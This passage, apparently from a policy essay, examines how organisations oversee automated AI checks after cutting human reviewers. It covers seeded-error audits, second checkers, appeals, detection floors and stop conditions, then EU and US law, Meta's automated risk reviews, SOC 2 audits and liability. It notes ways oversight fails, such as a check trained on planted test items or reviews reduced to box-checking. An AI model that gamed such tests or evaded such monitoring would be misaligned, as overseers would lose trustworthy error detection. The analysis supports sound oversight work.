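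The test takes staff time and has to be fairly large. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine catches at least 95 percent of a kind of error, an organisation has to seed about 60 examples, and the machine has to catch all of them. Changes in people's skill are harder to measure. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items is too imprecise to detect one period's loss of skill, so an organisation has to combine results from several people or wait longer between tests.

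The test misses any kind of error that nobody thought to plant, and it becomes worthless if reviewers learn to recognise the planted items or a developer trains the automated check on them.

### A second check and an appeal route

A second automated check, from a different model family, may catch some errors that the first misses. It can also take over when the first stops working, which makes the loss of human skill, the fourth premise, less dangerous. The organisation runs both checks on every item, sends disagreements to a person, and samples the items that both passed. The second check can cost from a few cents to several dollars per item. Because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, the organisation should measure how many more errors the second check catches before relying on it.

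A different kind of program may be a more independent check on a language model than another model would be. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on chemical records with those of a simpler rule-based grader. People checked all 51 records on which the two disagreed, all 12 that both flagged, and a random 49 that both accepted. All 49 were correct, but the model had misjudged 16 of the other 63, so disagreement was a good guide to where people should look. However, finding no errors in 49 records rules out only an error rate above about 6 percent, which is weak support for the researchers' decision to use the model as an automated auditor on a much larger collection.

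People affected by a decision can find errors too. EFF, the digital rights group, recommends that human moderators decide appeals promptly and that users be able to explain the context. Appeals weaken the second premise, that the organisation escapes much of the harm, because each contested mistake costs the organisation money. The effect is small, though. If users appeal 3 percent of a platform's removals and each appeal costs $10 to hear, appeals cost the platform an average of 30 cents per removal. The platform can reduce that cost further by making appeals hard to find.

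A reviewer hearing an appeal should judge the post before seeing the machine's decision. The platform should also record the share of appeals that succeed for each language and type of content, since a sudden rise suggests that the check has got worse. Letting people appeal when the platform rejects their reports would also reveal some missed threats.

### Keeping people able to work alone

A detection floor is a minimum rate at which an organisation's people can catch errors unaided, maintained even while its automated check is working well. It addresses the fourth premise. The organisation chooses a kind of error and a minimum rate, such as half of all cases. It regularly tests its people without the check and starts training them early enough for the training to work before their rate falls below the minimum.

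Gan and Gan calculate what a floor of 50 percent would cost in their simulation. The costs are in arbitrary units per period:

| Checker | Total cost without a floor | Extra cost of the floor | Extra cost if the organisation bears 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.835 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Strong | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.190 |

The first two columns of costs are for an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors. The floor raises its total cost by about 15 percent with the strongest checker and not at all with the other two. Even with the floor, the strongest checker's total is a third lower than the intermediate one's, so an organisation can afford both a better machine and a reserve of skilled people. The last column is for an organisation that bears only part of the harm, and there the floor costs extra with every checker. The organisations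 most likely to let skills fade would therefore have the most reason to resist a floor.

An organisation can accept more false alarms during an outage instead of keeping more skill. In the earlier example, this raised detection at the organisation with the strongest checker from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, just enough to meet the minimum. An organisation can also combine the two approaches, since meeting a 90 percent detection minimum takes about half as much skill at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent as at 5 percent.

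Gan and Gan describe the minimum-practice rules that already exist in nuclear power and aviation. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take a test and practise specified emergencies every year. US airline pilots may fly passengers only if they have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

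An organisation could ask its reviewers to spend seven 8-hour shifts, or about a tenth of a full-time job, checking without AI. It would have to record those hours. The 2016 audit mentioned earlier found that the US aviation regulator could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Hours are only a proxy for skill, so Gan and Gan propose basing the minimum hours on a detection target and testing whether reviewers meet that target.

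Sampling audits could provide much of this practice. If each check takes ten minutes, an audit of 10,000 items takes about 1,670 hours, or about 56 hours for each of 30 reviewers. But even if items were sampled by risk, each reviewer would encounter only about one real fault. To learn from the work, reviewers would need seeded errors among the audited items and quick feedback on what they missed.

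### Who can bring reviewers back

Someone has to act when an audit or test goes badly. Gaube and colleagues say that organisations must explicitly assign oversight roles and give the people in them enough understanding and control to intervene. An organisation can do this by naming a person who sees the audit results directly and can restore human review without approval from whoever saves money by removing it. This partly makes up for the lack of outside rules described in the fifth premise.

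The named person also needs reviewers to call on, so the organisation has to pay for a standby contract or keep a small team. To prevent that person from explaining away each bad result, written stop conditions should take effect automatically, and anyone who wants to override them should have to record why.

Doctronic's pilot shows why it matters who has the authority to restore human review. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which had the power to do so, declined because it considered the system safe. That may well have been the right decision, since physicians were still approving every renewal and the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in the first three months. But the office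 also exists to help companies try out AI, while the board's main concern was patient safety. An organisation faces the same choice when it decides whether its product manager or its head of safety can restore review.

### Will the safeguards survive?

Safeguards cost money, so an organisation that cuts its reviewers may eventually cut its safeguards too. Whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on how much of the harm from missed faults it bears. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the automated check deteriorates and lets through 2,000 extra faults, each doing $8,000 of damage. If the $100,000 audit would reveal the deterioration in time to prevent half of those faults, it prevents an expected $400,000 of harm a year. A company that bears 30 percent of the harm saves $120,000 and should keep the audit. One that bears 20 percent saves only $80,000 and has a financial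 reason to drop it.

Safeguards are still easier to defend than full human review, because they cost much less. The company that bears 30 percent of the harm has a reason to pay $100,000 for an audit even if it would never pay $10 million to have people check all one million items. But the audit will usually find nothing alarming, and after several such years, a manager who judges it by the number of faults it finds may conclude that it is a waste of money.

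An organisation can make the safeguards harder to drop by building them into its software. For example, the software could stop the automated check from approving items whenever the latest audit is overdue. Skipping the audit would then bring back human review, which would cost more than the audit. The Atomic Object team took informal precautions, which its software did not enforce.

An expiry date has a similar effect. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The company must submit monthly reports that include how often physicians agreed with the AI, and it can lose its permission if it breaches its obligations and cannot fix the breach. When the permission ends, the ordinary prescribing rules apply again, so the company has to justify any further exemption. A company can also set an expiry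 date for its own automated check, but its managers can extend that date whenever they like.

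## Laws, audits and liability

The last premise in the argument for worry is that existing rules and customers do not stop organisations from removing human review. European law is the strongest challenge to this premise because it requires human involvement at several points. But most of its rules concern whether a person is involved, not how many errors that person catches.

### Complaints and staffing on European platforms

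The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026.

The Act lets software make the first decision about a post, but a person has to be involved if a user complains. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means." Users can complain about a removal or about a post that the platform left up after they reported it, so the rule covers both kinds of mistake, but only if somebody notices and objects.

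"Supervision" could mean reading every complaint or just glancing at the answers that software proposes, and a low rate of reversals doesn't show which is happening. Rijo (2026), in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, reports that Apple's App Store has 687 moderators for 153 million users in the EU, and that Apple reversed only 8 of 370 account terminations on appeal. Apple's first decisions may have been nearly always right, or Apple may have reviewed the appeals in name only.

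Outside bodies disagree with platforms much more often. Eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms wrong in over 1,700 cases. People with strong cases are more likely to seek outside help, so 52 percent is not the error rate for all moderation, but it does show that the platforms' own procedures leave many mistakes uncorrected.

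The Act also makes platforms publish information about their moderation. Article 15 requires them to include indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires the largest platforms to report every six months how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language. Neither article sets a minimum number of moderators.

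The reports show large gaps in language coverage. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six companies and found that the smaller platforms have no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compared reports from late 2024 and early 2025, also found very limited moderation capacity in less widely spoken languages.

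Accuracy figures have been less useful. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's software acted without human review on 93.8 percent of rule-breaking content in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports about 112 million total removals, which implies roughly 2.5 million unconfirmed automated decisions. The 97.6 percent figure also excludes rule-breaking content that the software missed.

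A common reporting format, which platforms first used in early 2026, could help with this. It has fields for precision and recall in each language, and the European Commission says it makes platforms easier to compare. Recall by language could show whether results are worse outside English despite Meta's average improvement. But platforms still do the measuring themselves, and the accuracy of their recall figures depends on the human labels used to calculate them.

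The Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk are the closest it comes to a staffing requirement. The largest platforms must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and take reasonable measures against them, which can include more resources for moderation. Outside auditors assess these efforts every year, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) explain in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

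The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but its best-known cases have not concerned staffing. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for a campaign group, describes a focus on child safety and addictive design. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and to appeal, and *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (Euronews, 2026) reported a further step in December 2026. Easier appeals would give human reviewers more decisions to check, but only those that users contest.

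### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act addresses the people who oversee AI in more detail, but it covers little of the review described so far. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither list includes ordinary content moderation or code review. Article 2, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also excludes most testing and development before a system reaches the market, and therefore much rating and red-teaming. A separate rule requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with attacks, but it does not require people to carry out the attacks.

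The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

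Neither article requires anyone to measure whether these people catch errors. The articles set no minimum detection rate and no minimum amount of practice like those for reactor operators and airline pilots. Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so it does not limit how many decisions one person can oversee. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions for the police and border control.

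An organisation might therefore treat the duty as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of the law. A detection rate that suits a recruitment tool might be far too low for a medical device, and legislators can't know what is achievable in every field. Technical standards could supply the details, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

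The oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An organisation can therefore avoid the rules for years by putting a system into use before the relevant date and not changing its design significantly.

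The amendment kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but weakened a more general duty to train staff who work with AI. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

In the United States, Meta is legally required to review its own products, and it has automated much of that work. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion over its handling of personal data. The accompanying order requires Meta to review the privacy of every new or modified product before launch and record its decision. It also requires regular certifications by the chief executive and checks by an outside assessor.

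In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, citing internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90 percent of Meta's risk assessments, which cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. Human assessors previously had to approve a product before it could launch, but now the product team largely decides whether to ask for a human review. The Information also reported that product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable.

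The software relies on the team's answers. If nobody on the team realises that a new messaging feature will let strangers contact children, those answers may not reveal the risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

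Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Combining risk routing with an audit is sensible if the auditors are independent of the product teams and check enough projects. Low-risk changes could well make up 90 percent of the total. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, where wrongly labeling a change low-risk could do serious damage.

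Meta cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told the division that, because of automation, "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did," according to Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*. Meta did not disclose the number of risk jobs cut. The 600 cuts in the headline were in its separate AI unit.

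The FTC order did not prevent any of this, because it requires a review and a record, and software can produce both. The FTC could still argue that a particular automated review was inadequate. In 2023 the agency proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the outside assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied with the order. That would make it harder for Meta to rely on its own records, though it would not require a person to review each product.

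European rules may have had more effect. NPR reports that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still control decisions about products and data in the EU, so users there might be partly shielded from the change.

### Security audits and code approval

Many businesses ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's security controls. Phamous and colleagues, one of whom runs compliance at Vercel, argue that this audit does not require a second engineer to approve every code change. In their view, companies have to authorise, document, test and approve changes through a consistent process that an auditor can check, and manual review is only one way to do so.

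The way these audits work supports this view. The company first describes its own controls. The auditor then looks for evidence that the description is fair and that the controls are suitably designed to meet the company's commitments, as in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). In a Type 2 audit, the auditor also tests whether the company followed its controls over several months. If the company states that a second engineer approves every change, the auditor treats a change without that approval as an exception. If the company rewrites the control so that software approves low-risk changes, the auditor examines that process instead.

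The payment-card industry's security standard is similarly flexible. It requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, but its rules for human reviewers apply only if people do the review.

Vercel can fairly claim that its new process leaves a better record, since every change now gets a written risk assessment. That doesn't mean the process misses fewer faults, because the security changes that Vercel's classifier wrongly labels as low risk also come with a written reason. An auditor who finds complete records for 25 changes learns that the company followed its process, but not whether the classifier was right.

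A customer who wants people to review certain changes should name those changes in the contract. A SOC 2 report would then help the customer check whether the company kept that promise.

### When police need a warrant

Removing reviewers from a platform can also slow police investigations. US law requires platforms that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to investigators. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police can generally view a file without a warrant if a platform's employee has already viewed it. If only software has examined the file, opening it may count as a new search that needs a warrant.

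US appeals courts disagree about this. In the four cases below, software had matched a file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to that of a known illegal image. Investigators then opened the file without a warrant, although no platform employee had viewed it.

| Case | Appeals court | Did police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No |
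| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes |
| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes, but the court allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith |

The courts that required no warrant relied on the near certainty that a matching file is a copy of the known image. That argument is weaker when an AI model flags a previously unknown image. Better automated detection could therefore produce more reports that police cannot open immediately, including reports of recent abuse.

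Stanford researchers who interviewed investigators and platform staff found in 2024 that police were already receiving more of these reports than they could handle and often could not tell which ones were urgent. Many reports lacked important details, and platforms did not always record whether a person had viewed the file. Poor reports have several causes, so these findings do not show that replacing human reviewers made them worse.

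The platform has little financial reason to help. Suppose having a person view a flagged file costs the platform 50 cents, and getting a warrant costs the public $150. If police pursue 1 in 100 tips, skipping the human check saves the platform 50 cents per tip but costs the public an average of $1.50.

If viewing the file does the reviewer $15 worth of harm, as in the earlier example of a graphic video, human viewing is worthwhile on cost alone only if police pursue more than about 1 in 10 tips. A platform could limit harm to reviewers by asking them to view only images that match no known image and might show a child in immediate danger.

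### Making companies pay for missed errors

Liability makes a company pay for harm but lets it choose how to prevent that harm. In the decision rule, liability raises the share of harm that the company bears. In the first worked example, a $10 review prevented $24 of harm, and a company that bore 30 percent of the harm removed its reviewers. It would keep them if it bore more than about 42 percent. Liability would raise the company's share to that level if victims recovered compensation for just over one-sixth of the harm they now bear. With the improved machine, even full liability would not make the reviewer worth keeping.

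An EU directive shifts the cost of some harm back to companies by treating software, including AI, as a product. Victims can then claim for damage from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove a likely defect, a court can presume the defect. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer who received too small a refund because of faulty code. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made carelessness easier to prove in other cases involving AI.

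In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so someone who receives a threat that automated moderation missed usually cannot win damages from the platform. Claims over what a company's own AI writes have progressed further in court. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Stored conversations can make this kind of harm easier to trace than harm from a faulty decision that leaves no record.

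Joint claims can address some harms that are spread over many people. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. Few rejected applicants could afford such a case alone. But someone first has to suspect that software caused the rejections and notice a pattern in them.

Even a victim who knows about the error may be unable to show that removing the reviewer caused the harm. In a claim for carelessness, the victim generally has to show that a reviewer would more likely than not have prevented it. In the worked example, reviewers would have caught 30 of the 60 faults that the earlier machine missed, which is exactly half. They would have caught only 6 of the 20 that the improved machine missed, so each of those 20 victims could show only a 30 percent chance that a reviewer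 would have prevented the harm, and the company might owe nothing to any of them. This could happen even if each fault did $40,000 of damage, enough to make keeping the reviewers better for society. Liability for a defective product avoids this problem, because the victim has to prove a defect in the product rather than the effect of removing a reviewer.

Insurance can make the incentive stronger or weaker. If an insurer covers every missed fault for a fixed premium, the company loses almost nothing from an additional fault and has less reason to pay reviewers. If the premium instead fell as measured detection rates rose, the company would save money by keeping effective reviewers or by replacing them with a better machine. In 2025 Armilla, a company that tests AI systems, began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than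 it did in an initial assessment. An insurer that sells such a policy has to know how well the system works, so it may demand tests that the insured company would otherwise skip.

Other insurers have moved away from covering AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses, drafted by the insurance-data company Verisk, that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for more of the harm, which gives it more reason to check its AI. The effect is weaker for a small company that could not pay a large judgment, because it can lose little more than its own assets.

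Liability and insurance do little about harm for which nobody makes a claim. If a chatbot becomes slightly too flattering, or a platform wrongly deletes a million posts, few users lose enough to sue, and some never learn that anything went wrong. Regulators could still detect such errors by checking a random sample of the company's decisions, without waiting for a complaint.
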